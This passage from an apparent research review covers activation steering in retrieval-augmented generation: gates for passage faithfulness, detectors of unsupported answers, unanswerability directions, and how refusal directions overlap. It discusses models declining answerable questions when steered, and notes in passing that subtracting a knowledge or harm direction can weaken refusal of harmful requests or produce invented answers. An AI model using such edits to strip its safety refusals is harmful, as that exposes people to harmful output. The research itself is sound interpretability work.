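| SQuAD | 68.2 | 76.0 | 84.3 | 85.5 |
| Average | 56.0 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 75.9 |

The gates raised the smaller model's score by 11 points and the larger model's by less than 1. The smaller model lost 1.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the damage to its other abilities was slight.

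Li and colleagues also trained gates with one fixed value of g per layer, regardless of the input. The smaller model averaged 59.9 on HotpotQA, SearchQA and TriviaQA without gates, 60.2 with fixed gates and 69.1 with input-dependent gates. This comparison is the most direct evidence that adjusting to the input helps, although the fixed gates also had far fewer parameters to train. For Qwen3-8B, the fixed gates scored 78.3 and the input-dependent ones 79.2.

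Only part of the smaller model's gain reflects better use of the passage. When Li and colleagues rewarded only the format of the answer, the model still made more than half of the gain, averaging 65.2 on the same three datasets. On ConFiQA, which they did not train on, the gates raised Qwen3-8B's exact-match score from 27.2% to 28.6% on single facts and from 21.3% to 30.3% on chains with one false fact.

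A method that requires no training gave less stable results. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) traces unfaithful answers to later feed-forward layers that overwrite information from the passage. It finds these layers by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passage, then corrects the activations. In Li and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on the six datasets from 56.0 to 60.8 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 75.1 to 61.0. A developer who chose CoRect based on the smaller model's results could therefore make the larger model much worse.

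A system can also choose the steering direction for each question. In Zhao and Wu's method, TASK, each stored note has an address that selects either a vector for adopting the note or one for holding back. This is meant to stop the model from using irrelevant notes, which it did more often with a fixed vector.

### Detecting the problem before intervening

Another way to spare good answers is to intervene only after a detector raises an alarm. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector called RAGLens for answers that contradict or go beyond the supplied text. It runs the finished answer through a model and records the highest value that each SAE latent reaches on any token. It then keeps the latents with the most mutual information about whether the answer is unsupported, and adds up their contributions:

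score = β + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₃(z₃) + …

Each f is a curve fitted to one latent, so a developer can see which latents caused a warning and on which words. One latent in Llama-3.1-8B responds to unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" in an answer whose source never mentioned an age. Another responds to words that the source supports, and lowers the score.

On human-labelled answers from Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, the detector's AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.90. Asking Llama2-7B to reason about whether answers were faithful gave an AUC of 0.48 on one dataset, no better than guessing. These tests include summaries and descriptions of data as well as question answering, so they cover longer outputs than most steering experiments.

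Training data limits how well the detector transfers. The Llama2-7B version scored 0.80 on AggreFact, which contains one kind of task, after training on RAGTruth, which contains several. When trained on AggreFact and tested on RAGTruth, it scored only 0.53. A detector can check text written by another model, but its latents come from one model's SAE, so changing that model means training a new detector.

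Repairing unsupported answers worked less well than detecting them. At this stage, Xiong and colleagues used written prompts instead of editing activations, telling Llama2-7B that its answer might be unsupported and asking it to revise. Human annotators judged 71% of a sample of 45 original answers unsupported, compared with 62% after a general warning and 56% after a warning that pointed to specific words. Across all 450 answers, the share that GPT-4o judged unsupported fell only from 37.8% to 34.2% with the more specific warning. Some of this improvement may come simply from giving the model a second attempt.

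Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, present ProbeRAG, a system that checks whether a passage contradicts the model's memory before the model answers. GPT-4o splits the passage into single statements, and a search model keeps those most similar to the question. A probe then reads the model's activations on each remaining statement and predicts whether the statement contradicts the model's memory. The system puts markers around the statements flagged as contradictory, and further training teaches the model to pay more attention to the marked text.

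On ConFiQA, ProbeRAG raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score from 49.0% to 91.7% on single facts and from 22.5% to 87.7% on chains of false facts. On SQuAD, which has ordinary passages, the score rose from 46.0% to 53.3%. These gains are much larger than those from the gates, but they can't be credited to the probe alone because they also reflect cleaner passages and retraining. The baselines also differ between studies. Given the passages, Qwen3-8B scored 64.2% on ConFiQA's single-fact questions in Gao and colleagues' test and 27.2% in Li and colleagues'.

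The probe detects when a passage disagrees with the model's memory but not which of the two is right, so the retrained model would attend more to such passages whether they are correct or false.

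## Can steering make a model decline when the passage lacks the answer?

Steering can make a model decline almost every time the passage lacks the answer, but the model then declines almost as often when the passage does contain it. Models contain an imperfect internal signal that an answer is missing. Using that signal to decide whether to intervene has worked better than adding it as a vector to every prompt.

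### Does the model register the gap?

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They tested three models, with 11 to 30 billion parameters, on questions from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions need facts from several paragraphs. Some of the supplied passages lacked the answer. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained a probe on the last layer's activation at the first token of the reply, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples.

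They scored both the replies and the probes with a classification version of F1. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a plain prompt, the models usually answered anyway, and their replies scored between 5.7 and 46.3 out of 100, while the probes scored between 75.5 and 90.4. Probes trained on the first layer, before the model had processed the text, never exceeded 48.4, so the wording of the questions alone doesn't explain the higher scores.

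To check whether Flan-UL2 used this information, the researchers erased it by altering the activation just enough that no linear classifier could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The F1 score of the model's own replies on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Its exact-match score on answerable questions fell less, from 87.1% to 82.0%. The model was therefore already using some of this information, but too weakly to decline reliably.

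The strength of the signal depends on what is wrong with the passage. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave models three kinds of document: relevant ones that supported the answer, distracting ones that covered a similar topic without supporting it, and random ones retrieved for a different question. The table shows how often two models declined TriviaQA questions that they could not answer from memory.

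| Model | Relevant document | Distracting document | Random document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 7.0% | 74.2% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 11.9% | 12.8% | 19.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout, instruction-tuned | 6.9% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, base | 0.6% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

These rates come from only 42 to 50 questions per model, but the pattern is clear. Instruction tuning greatly increases abstention, and models abstain far more often when the passage is on the wrong subject than when it is on the right subject but lacks the answer. This is a problem for RAG because search systems mostly return the second kind of passage, such as a wiki page that lists every horse armor except the copper one.

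Random documents also moved the final-layer activation furthest from its value for the question alone, and models declined more often when the activation had moved far. This is weak evidence that the movement causes models to decline, because the final-layer activation determines the first word of the reply and so must differ when the model is about to decline.

In Llama 4 Scout, prompts with random documents formed a separate cluster by about layer 23. Prompts with relevant documents and prompts with distracting ones stayed mixed until about layer 35 and still overlapped at the end. The model apparently detects an off-topic document earlier and more clearly than a missing answer. An abstention vector built from random documents may therefore represent "off topic" rather than "answer missing".

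### Finding a direction for unanswerability

Most of the unanswerable questions that Lavi and colleagues used to build their direction come with passages that look relevant. In their versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue, a similar paragraph replaces one that contains needed information. They also used SQuAD 2.0 and RepLiQA. RepLiQA's documents were written for the dataset and appear nowhere on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. Each dataset supplied 1,200 questions for building the direction, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing, half of them unanswerable.

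They ran Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on these questions and recorded the activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, after the question and just before the reply. For every layer and every one of these positions, they computed a difference in means between unanswerable and answerable questions. They then added each of these candidate directions to the model's activations to see which one best produced abstention. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer, and both models write that word starting with the token "un". If p_i is the probability of "un" after validation question i, with the candidate added, the candidate's score over K questions is

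score = (1/K) · Σ [log p_i − log(1 − p_i)]

Suppose a candidate direction gives "un" a probability of 0.9 on the first of two validation questions and 0.2 on the second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39, so the candidate's score is their average, about 0.41. The selected direction came from layer 16 of 32 in Llama and from layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma.

The score rises whenever "un" becomes more likely on any validation question, even though half of the questions are answerable. The rule therefore selects the direction that best makes the model say "unanswerable", and it doesn't penalize declining answerable questions.

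### The direction as a detector

To classify a new question, Lavi and colleagues scale the direction to length 1, written v̂, and use it as a probe:

φ = h · v̂

If φ exceeds a threshold τ, they label the question unanswerable. They choose τ on the validation questions to come as close as possible to flagging every unanswerable question and no answerable ones.

When each direction was tested on the dataset used to build it, it caught an average of 83.6% of unanswerable questions in Llama and 81.9% in Gemma across the four datasets. A trained classifier caught slightly more, at 87.0% and 86.4%. On the other datasets, the classifier's recall dropped by 30.2% on average, compared with 7.4% for the direction.

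Recall alone overstates how well the direction transfers between datasets. When Lavi and colleagues applied the direction and threshold from SQuAD to MuSiQue, Llama's recall rose from 80.3% to 97.9%, but the detector also flagged 83.6% of the answerable questions as unanswerable. In the reverse transfer, the MuSiQue threshold caught only 18.5% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions.

The main problem is the threshold. Typical values of φ differ between datasets, but within each dataset unanswerable questions still tend to score higher than answerable ones. After Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using labelled questions from the new dataset, performance came within 2.6% of that of a direction built from that dataset. They did not recalibrate the classifier this way, so part of the direction's advantage after calibration may come from the extra labels.

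Some of the detector's remaining errors come from wrong labels in the dataset, which the researchers found in 26 of the 100 mistakes they inspected. For example, the dataset marked a question about where in the body the ileum is as unanswerable, even though the passage called the ileum the last part of the small intestine.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B. They asked the model whether a passage contained enough information, and compared its reply with a difference in means and with two trained methods: a small network that edits activations, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table shows the share of correct judgements on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue.

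| Method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Difference in means | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |

Training improved judgements on familiar data and worsened them elsewhere, presumably because the trained methods learned quirks of one dataset. However, the difference in means again got a new threshold on each dataset, while the trained methods got no adjustment. Luo and colleagues set this threshold at the median score of unlabelled questions, which works because exactly half of their questions were unanswerable. If only 10% of a system's questions were unanswerable, a median threshold would still flag half of all questions, so at least 40% of all questions would be flagged wrongly.

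Lavi and colleagues' directions also detect other kinds of unanswerable questions. With a new threshold, they scored an F1 of 71 to 79 on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions include matters of opinion and ones that science hasn't settled. They scored only 59 to 62 on questions with false premises.

### The direction as a steering vector

For the causal test, Lavi and colleagues multiplied v̂ by a steering strength α and added the result at v̂'s chosen layer and position. At α = 2, averaged over the datasets and models, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. At α = −2, they abstained on 19.4% of unanswerable questions and 2.0% of answerable ones.

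So the direction does control abstention, but at full strength (α = 2) the model declines almost as often when the passage contains the answer as when it lacks it. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, it would choose correctly between answering and declining 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

The arithmetic explains why. Because v̂ has length 1, the steered activation's score is

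φ′ = (h + α·v̂) · v̂ = φ + α

Adding a fixed vector raises every question's score φ by the same amount, α. If α is 2, scores of 1 and 3 become 3 and 5, still 2 apart. If the model declines whenever φ exceeds some threshold, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold by α, so the model declines more unanswerable questions only by also declining more answerable ones. Later layers may respond in more complicated ways, but a fixed vector gives them no new information about the passage.

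Moderate steering toward declining could still improve a model that almost never declines, if its user minds unsupported answers more than needless refusals. But a model that always declines is no more useful than a program that prints "The document does not say" every time. Someone who pastes in a contract and asks for the notice period wants the number if it is there.

### Single latents for both decisions

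*Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to control whether Llama-3.1-8B follows the passage or its memory, and whether it answers or declines. Each SQuAD question came with either its own passage or a Wikipedia passage without the correct answer. The prompt instructed the model to write "Unknown" if the passage had no relevant information.

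They classed a reply as memory-based if it was the same with and without the passage and did not appear in the passage. They classed it as passage-based if it changed when the passage was added and appeared in the passage. For the second choice, they compared "Unknown" replies with specific answers taken from the passage.

For each latent at the last token of the prompt, they then calculated a separation score from 500 examples of each behaviour:

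s = share of target examples with the latent active − share of the others with it active

A latent active on 450 of 500 refusals and 100 of 500 answers scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Only about 11% of latents were active at different rates on refusals and answers, and fewer than 1% of those had rates that differed by more than 0.2. The latents with the largest differences were mostly in the middle layers.

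Xin and colleagues steered with one latent at a time, adding its direction at whichever strength from 1 to 80 worked best. They tested each change on 300 questions where the model had shown the opposite behaviour. The best latents switched nearly 100% of memory-based replies to passage-based ones, and nearly 100% of refusals to answers. Some latents changed more than 90% of answers to refusals. Switching replies from the passage to memory was hardest. Randomly chosen latents did much worse on average.

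The same latents worked about as well in the instruction-tuned version of the model. When the prompt contained two to five documents instead of one, the best refusal and answer latents still succeeded about 80% of the time or more.

These rates measure how often steering changes the model's behaviour, and give little evidence of whether the model can judge when to change it. Each test used only questions on which the model had behaved in the opposite way, so a latent that forced "Unknown" on every prompt would score 100%. A switch toward the passage also didn't have to produce a correct answer, since a reply counted if enough of its words matched the document. In the paper's example, the model is asked which company used Saint Helena as a port and correctly recalls the East India Company. Steering changes the answer to "British government", copied from a passage about the island's economy.

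Xin and colleagues also tested whether the latents induced the decision to decline or only the word "Unknown". They changed the instruction to ask for "NULL" instead, and tried 11 latents that had induced "Unknown" more than 90% of the time. The success rate fell to roughly zero for the six latents from layers 22 to 31, but much less for the five from layers 12 to 19. On one question, a latent from layer 15 produced "NULL", while one from layer 29 still produced "Unknown" and one from layer 31 repeated "unknown" over and over.

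Lavi and colleagues' selection rule has the same weakness in principle, because it rewards a single token. Their directions come from middle layers, which is reassuring, but they did not report testing a different refusal word.

Xin and colleagues then looked at retrieval heads, which are attention heads that copy text from the prompt. They picked the four heads that most often attended to the token the model was about to write. These heads attended mostly to the passage when the model answered from it, and more to the word "Unknown" in the instruction when the model declined. Steering toward refusal shifted attention from the passage to that word, and steering toward the passage did the reverse. Steering with random latents changed attention little.

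On this account, the model declines partly by copying the refusal word from its instructions. Xin and colleagues call the shift direct evidence of the latents' causal role. It shows that the latents affect the heads, but not that the heads change the answer. To show that, they would have to steer while holding the heads' attention fixed. The four heads are in layers 16 to 26, so the latents from layers 29 to 31 can't act through them when the model writes its first word. Those latents probably raise the score of "Unknown" more directly.

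### Steering only past a threshold

The detector and the steering vector can work together. The system first measures φ and then steers only the questions that look unanswerable:

h′ = h + α·v̂ if φ > τ, otherwise h′ = h

With v̂ = (1, 0, 0), τ = 2 and α = 2, the activation (1, 2, 3) scores 1 and stays as it is. The activation (3, 2, 3) scores 3 and becomes (5, 2, 3).

Lavi and colleagues did not test this combination, but their detection rates are enough for an estimate. The estimate here is for 1,000 questions of each kind, using Llama-3 with the direction built on SQuAD. For simplicity, it assumes that the model declines every question it is steered on and answers all the others.

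| Rule | Questions | Unanswerable but answered | Answerable but declined | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never steer | Any | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Always steer | Any | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Steer past SQuAD's threshold | SQuAD | 197 | 148 | 345 |
| Steer past SQuAD's threshold | MuSiQue | 21 | 836 | 857 |
| Steer past a recalibrated threshold | MuSiQue | 233 | 228 | 461 |

The gate removes about two-thirds of the errors on SQuAD. With the same threshold on MuSiQue, it is barely better than steering every input, but recalibrating the threshold recovers most of the benefit.

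The gate can cause more errors than it prevents when most passages contain the answer. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 MuSiQue questions are unanswerable. With the recalibrated threshold, the gate stops 77 unsupported answers and misses 23, but it also declines 205 answerable questions. Nearly three-quarters of its refusals are mistakes, and it makes 228 errors in total, compared with 100 if the model never declined. The gate is worth using only if an unsupported answer does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless refusal. With a stricter threshold, the gate would decline fewer answerable questions but miss more unanswerable ones.

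Once a gate has decided that the model should decline, steering adds little, because the software could return a fixed message. Luo and colleagues' system does this when the score indicates a missing answer. Steering might still help the model explain what the passage lacks, but these experiments didn't test that.

Luo and colleagues also found that one intervention can weaken the detector that another relies on. Their trained network edits activations to improve answers, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B these edits lowered the detector's AUC on SQuAD 2.0 from 0.836 to 0.782. A small second network, trained to reconstruct the unedited activation, raised it to 0.811. On a reasoning test, the loss was much smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model. A developer who steers a model toward the passage and also wants a gate should therefore test the gate with steering on, or read the score at a layer below the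 edit.

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tested gated steering directly. They chose three latents associated with abstaining and three associated with answering, then strengthened the first set and weakened the second. A gate between 0 and 1 scales the edit, according to how active the abstention latents already are. To score the result, they took the harmonic mean of A, the accuracy on answerable questions, and U, the rate of correct abstention:

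HM = 2·A·U / (A + U)

A model that declines everything has A = 0 and scores zero, so blanket refusal can't win.

On questions about images, the gated edit raised correct abstention from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 31.5%. Adding a fixed bonus to the "Unanswerable" option lowered accuracy about as much, to 31.2%, but raised abstention only to 43.3%, so the gated edit did more than shift every question toward refusal. The SAE itself contributed little. The harmonic mean of abstention and accuracy was 38.7 with the SAE latents and 38.2 with a vector built from raw activations.

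The gain was clearer on mathematical problems with missing or inconsistent information. Qwen3.5-2B's correct abstention rose from 71.0% to 88.2%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. On MuSiQue, the only text test built on supplied passages, the method did slightly worse than no steering. Abstention rose from 83.3% to 85.7%, but the harmonic mean fell from 61.1 to 59.9. The latents came from a collection of maths problems, which may be why they didn't help. Hasanov and colleagues also suspect that, in questions needing several facts, the gap appears only once the model starts to connect them, after the gate takes its measurement.

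## Is declining for lack of evidence the same as declining for lack of knowledge?

A model can decline because the passage lacks the answer, because it doesn't know the answer, because the question is ambiguous or because the request is harmful. The experiments suggest that several partly overlapping internal directions control these responses. If a single direction controlled all four, a vector built for any one of them would also trigger the others. Most of the experiments use questions without a passage, so they are only indirect evidence about declining when a passage lacks the answer.

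### Directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

Itai and colleagues built one direction for each of three causes of declining, using 64 pairs of prompts per direction. The two prompts in a pair share a template and differ only in the part that gives the model a reason to decline.

| Cause | Prompt to decline | Prompt to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
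| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented title) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harm | Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door. | Write a tutorial on how to draft a weekly meal plan. |

They steered Qwen3-4B with each direction and tested it on 128 other pairs per cause. Adding a direction in some of the middle layers raised abstention on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things. For all three causes, it also made the model decline more prompts it should have answered. Subtracting a direction lowered abstention for all three. Random directions had no clear effect.

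Steering with the direction for one cause of abstention also changed abstention for other causes, but unevenly. The ambiguity direction changed abstention on missing knowledge but not on harmful requests, while the knowledge and harm directions each changed abstention for both other causes. In one test, the model was asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. Without steering, it replied that it did not recall such a character, but with the harm direction subtracted, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Conversely, a developer who subtracts the knowledge direction to reduce needless refusals risks weakening the model's refusal of harmful requests.

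Small overlaps between the directions may explain these effects, because even a small overlap can matter when the steering is strong. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine was 0.19 between knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Unrelated directions in this model typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. Adding 16 units of the harm direction moves the activation about 16 × 0.19, or 3 units, along the knowledge direction, and the directions had noticeable effects even at low strengths.

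None of these conditions removes evidence from a passage. The knowledge pairs change what the question is about, while removing the answer would change only the supplied text.

### How much do the causes share?

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much larger overlap. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each set on a single topic, such as looking up a phone number. Each set contained a question about something invented or unsupported, a request for something sensitive, and an answerable control for each. At the layer where the knowledge and safety directions were most alike, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with versions they had trained further to decline.

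The choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap between 0.19 and these figures. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which every model declined both problem prompts and answered both controls, so both directions were bound to reflect that the model was about to decline. Itai and colleagues checked the wording of their pairs but did not select them by the model's response. The shared topics may also have made the two causes harder to tell apart, since a model could decline to find an invented person's phone number for privacy reasons.

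Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to declining, then settles on a reason in its later layers. In the final layer, the logit lens linked the direction shared by both kinds of refusal to words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the knowledge and safety directions separated words such as "presently", for missing knowledge, from "illegal" and "privacy", for safety. The order of the two steps is less certain. A classifier trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge prompts, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety prompts. This imbalance was already present in the early layers, which suggests that some information about the reason is there from the start.

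*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of underspecified requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these refusals were distinct, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between appropriate and needless refusals. Different directions may therefore activate the same mechanism for declining. If so, showing that a vector makes a model decline is weak evidence that it represents missing evidence, because a vector for almost any kind of refusal could do the same.

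### Latents for unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE latents that show whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 2B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each latent much as Xin and colleagues did, by how much more often it was active on the last token of unknown names than of known ones. They calculated this score for each type and chose the latent with the highest minimum score, so a latent that scored 0.4 on every type would rank above one that scored 0.9 on films but 0.1 on cities. The chosen latent is active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

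Adding this latent's direction made the chat version of the model decline almost every test question about unknown names. It even declined to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Strengthening a matching latent for known names had the opposite effect, and the model invented a birth date for a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. Ferrando and colleagues also found a possible mechanism. Later attention heads normally retrieve facts from the name's position, and steering with the unknown-name latent reduced their attention to it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

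A signal for whether a name is familiar could mislead a system that answers from documents. If a user asks who runs Starbucks and supplies only the report on store closures, the model should decline, but a gate based on this latent would probably let it answer because "Starbucks" is a familiar name. The gate would probably also make the model decline a question about a product that appears only in a supplied internal manual, because the product's name is unfamiliar, even though the model should answer from the manual.

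### Does the model use these latents?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the steering effect in Gemma 2 2B. Out of 400 questions about unknown names, the model declined 132 without steering and 316 with it. They then set the latent to chosen values at the last token of the name. A value near the top of its normal range raised the abstention rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The value that the original steering produces, higher than any they saw without steering, raised the rate by 12 points.

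Che and Li also paired 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones. The model declined 41 more of the unknown questions than of the known ones. Giving the known questions the latent's values from their unknown partners closed 12% of this gap, or about five questions. The reverse swap closed 7%, or about three. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. Setting a direction for refusing instructions to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points, so the test can detect an effect.

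The latent for known names did no better. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none.

The difference-in-means direction between unknown and known names accounted for more of the abstention, though its effect differed by model. In Llama-3.1-8B, inserting the value from an unknown name reproduced 89% of the gap in abstention, but inserting one from a known name removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. So the direction was nearly enough to cause abstention in Llama, but Llama could abstain almost as often without it.

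These results are good evidence that the single latent is not the main control on refusal at that token, though it could still matter elsewhere. Ferrando and colleagues had altered Gemma's weights so that no layer could write along the latent's direction, and refusals fell sharply. Che and Li edited only one layer and one token. Their own test with the refusal direction shows how much the scope of an edit matters: zeroing that direction in one place lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45.

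In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best latent separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.81, but steering with it did not make the model better at declining the right questions. Switching off 200 latents together raised wrong answers on known names from 62% to 77% and cut correct ones from 8% to zero. Since the model answered so few correctly even before this change, it may not have known many of these names well.

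### Detecting ignorance and causing abstention

A direction that detects unfamiliar names may work poorly for making the model decline. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that probes on Gemma 2 2B perfectly distinguished invented names from real ones from layer 5 onward. But steering with the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of names made the model decline less often and invent more.

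They also built two directions from the model's output vectors for single words. The detection direction favoured cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", and the refusal direction favoured words such as "cannot". The cosine between them was 0.12, which Galeone and colleagues treat as a small but real alignment. However, the two word lists share some words, which alone would give a cosine of 0.11 if all the word vectors had equal length and were at right angles to each other.

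Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between a good probe and a difference in means:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ measures how much activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives more weight to entries that vary little, which helps a probe. A very large λ gives the ordinary difference in means. Suppose the means differ by (2, 1) and the two entries vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1. The direction is proportional to (0.5, 1) at λ = 0, to (1, 1) at λ = 2, and to nearly (2, 1) at very large λ.

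The researchers compared directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For "unknown", the two directions raised abstention about equally in Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, but the difference in means raised it more in Llama-3.1-8B.

The same experiment shows which errors this kind of steering prevents. Sadeghi and Becker asked 4,000 PopQA questions without passages and collected a main answer and five samples for each. If none of the six answers was correct, they called the error uncertain when at most two samples repeated the main answer and confident when at least four did. The table shows how much steering toward "unknown" raised abstention, in percentage points.

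| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

Steering mostly stopped errors when the model was already unsure of its answer. This may limit its use with documents, because a passage can make a wrong answer look certain. A model that reads the closures report and mistakes Mike Grams for the chief executive might name him every time, and a vector like this one might not prevent that.

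The "unknown" direction may also reflect refusal more than ignorance, because between 68% and 92% of the examples used to find it were questions the model already declined. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in Qwen3-1.7B, where a refusal probe mainly detected the stock opening "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". That opening would make no sense as a reply to someone asking about a notice period that their contract doesn't state.

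### Uneven transfer on images

Dr. No, the gated method of Hasanov and colleagues, shows that the reason a question is unanswerable can matter a lot. To find latents for image questions, they created unanswerable examples by swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise, or removing the correct answer from the options. On these examples, one latent separated abstentions from correct answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998.

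They then steered LLaVA 1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images, on pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. The table shows how often the model handled both questions in a pair correctly. The last column gives the best result from a simpler method, which rejects an answer when a measure of the model's confidence is too low.

| Why the question is unanswerable | Unsteered | Dr. No | Best confidence threshold |
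| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| The correct option is missing | 24.6% | 30.2% | 41.3% |

Dr. No improved on the unsteered model in every row, but it beat the best confidence threshold only when the question didn't fit the image. It did worst when the correct option was missing, even though a quarter of the original unanswerable examples were missing it. The researchers kept only the examples that the unsteered model correctly declined, which may have removed many of these.

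A question that is missing its correct option resembles a passage that is on topic but lacks the answer, because both look normal. The comparison is loose, since the image still shows the answer. But it is consistent with Dr. No's failure to improve results on MuSiQue, where the passages also look relevant.

### What follows for missing evidence

The closest test of missing evidence uses video. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) simulated physical scenes and hid the outcome behind a wall in some of them. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a direction for hidden outcomes carried over to other kinds of scene and to text. Other directions came from videos of chaotic scenes, such as tumbling dice, that stopped before the outcome was settled. These did not carry over and were nearly at right angles to the first kind. So this model seems to represent hidden evidence and unpredictable outcomes differently,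 although both call for the same reply.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that a linear probe on one middle layer could classify retrieved text as sufficient, insufficient or contradictory in 16 models, with accuracy of up to 91%. Together with Lavi and colleagues' direction for unanswerability, this is good evidence that models carry a signal about the passage itself. These results don't show that steering along this signal would leave other kinds of refusal unchanged.

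A direct test would vary the passage and the model's knowledge separately:

| | Passage contains the answer | Passage lacks the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model knows the answer | Answer | Decline |
| Model doesn't know the answer | Answer | Decline |

Subtracting the left column's average activation from the right column's would give a vector for missing evidence, with knowledge balanced across the two columns. Subtracting the top row's average from the bottom row's would give a vector for missing knowledge. Researchers could then steer with each vector and count refusals in all four cells, as well as refusals of harmful and ambiguous requests.

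The top right cell, where the model knows the answer but the passage doesn't give it, matters most for a system that must answer only from its documents. A detector of missing knowledge won't trigger in this case, so the model is likely to answer from memory. Developers of such systems should therefore derive the abstention signal from passages with and without the answer, and test it on facts the model already knows.

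## How does steering compare with simply instructing the model?

When a passage contradicts a model's memory, a well-worded prompt often works about as well as a fixed steering vector, and using both usually works better than either alone. Newer, trained vectors can beat prompts at other tasks, such as working a given topic into a reply, but their developers did not test them on supplied passages. For deciding when to decline, a model's activations indicate that an answer is missing better than its own replies do, although the comparison is uneven.

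### The wording of the prompts

Anand and colleagues tested ContextFocus with a plain prompt and an "opinion" prompt. Lavi and colleagues used an "abstain-aware" prompt for unanswerable questions.

| Prompt | Main wording |
| --- | --- |
| Plain | "Please answer the following question according to the given context." |
| Opinion | The plain instruction, then: Bob said, "[passage]". [Question] in Bob's opinion? |
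| Abstain-aware | "First make sure if it can be answered by the passage." If not, reply "unanswerable". |

The opinion prompt comes from Zhou and colleagues (2023). For the Starbucks example, it would read: "Bob said, 'Brian Niccol is the CEO of Starbucks.' Who is Starbucks' CEO in Bob's opinion?"

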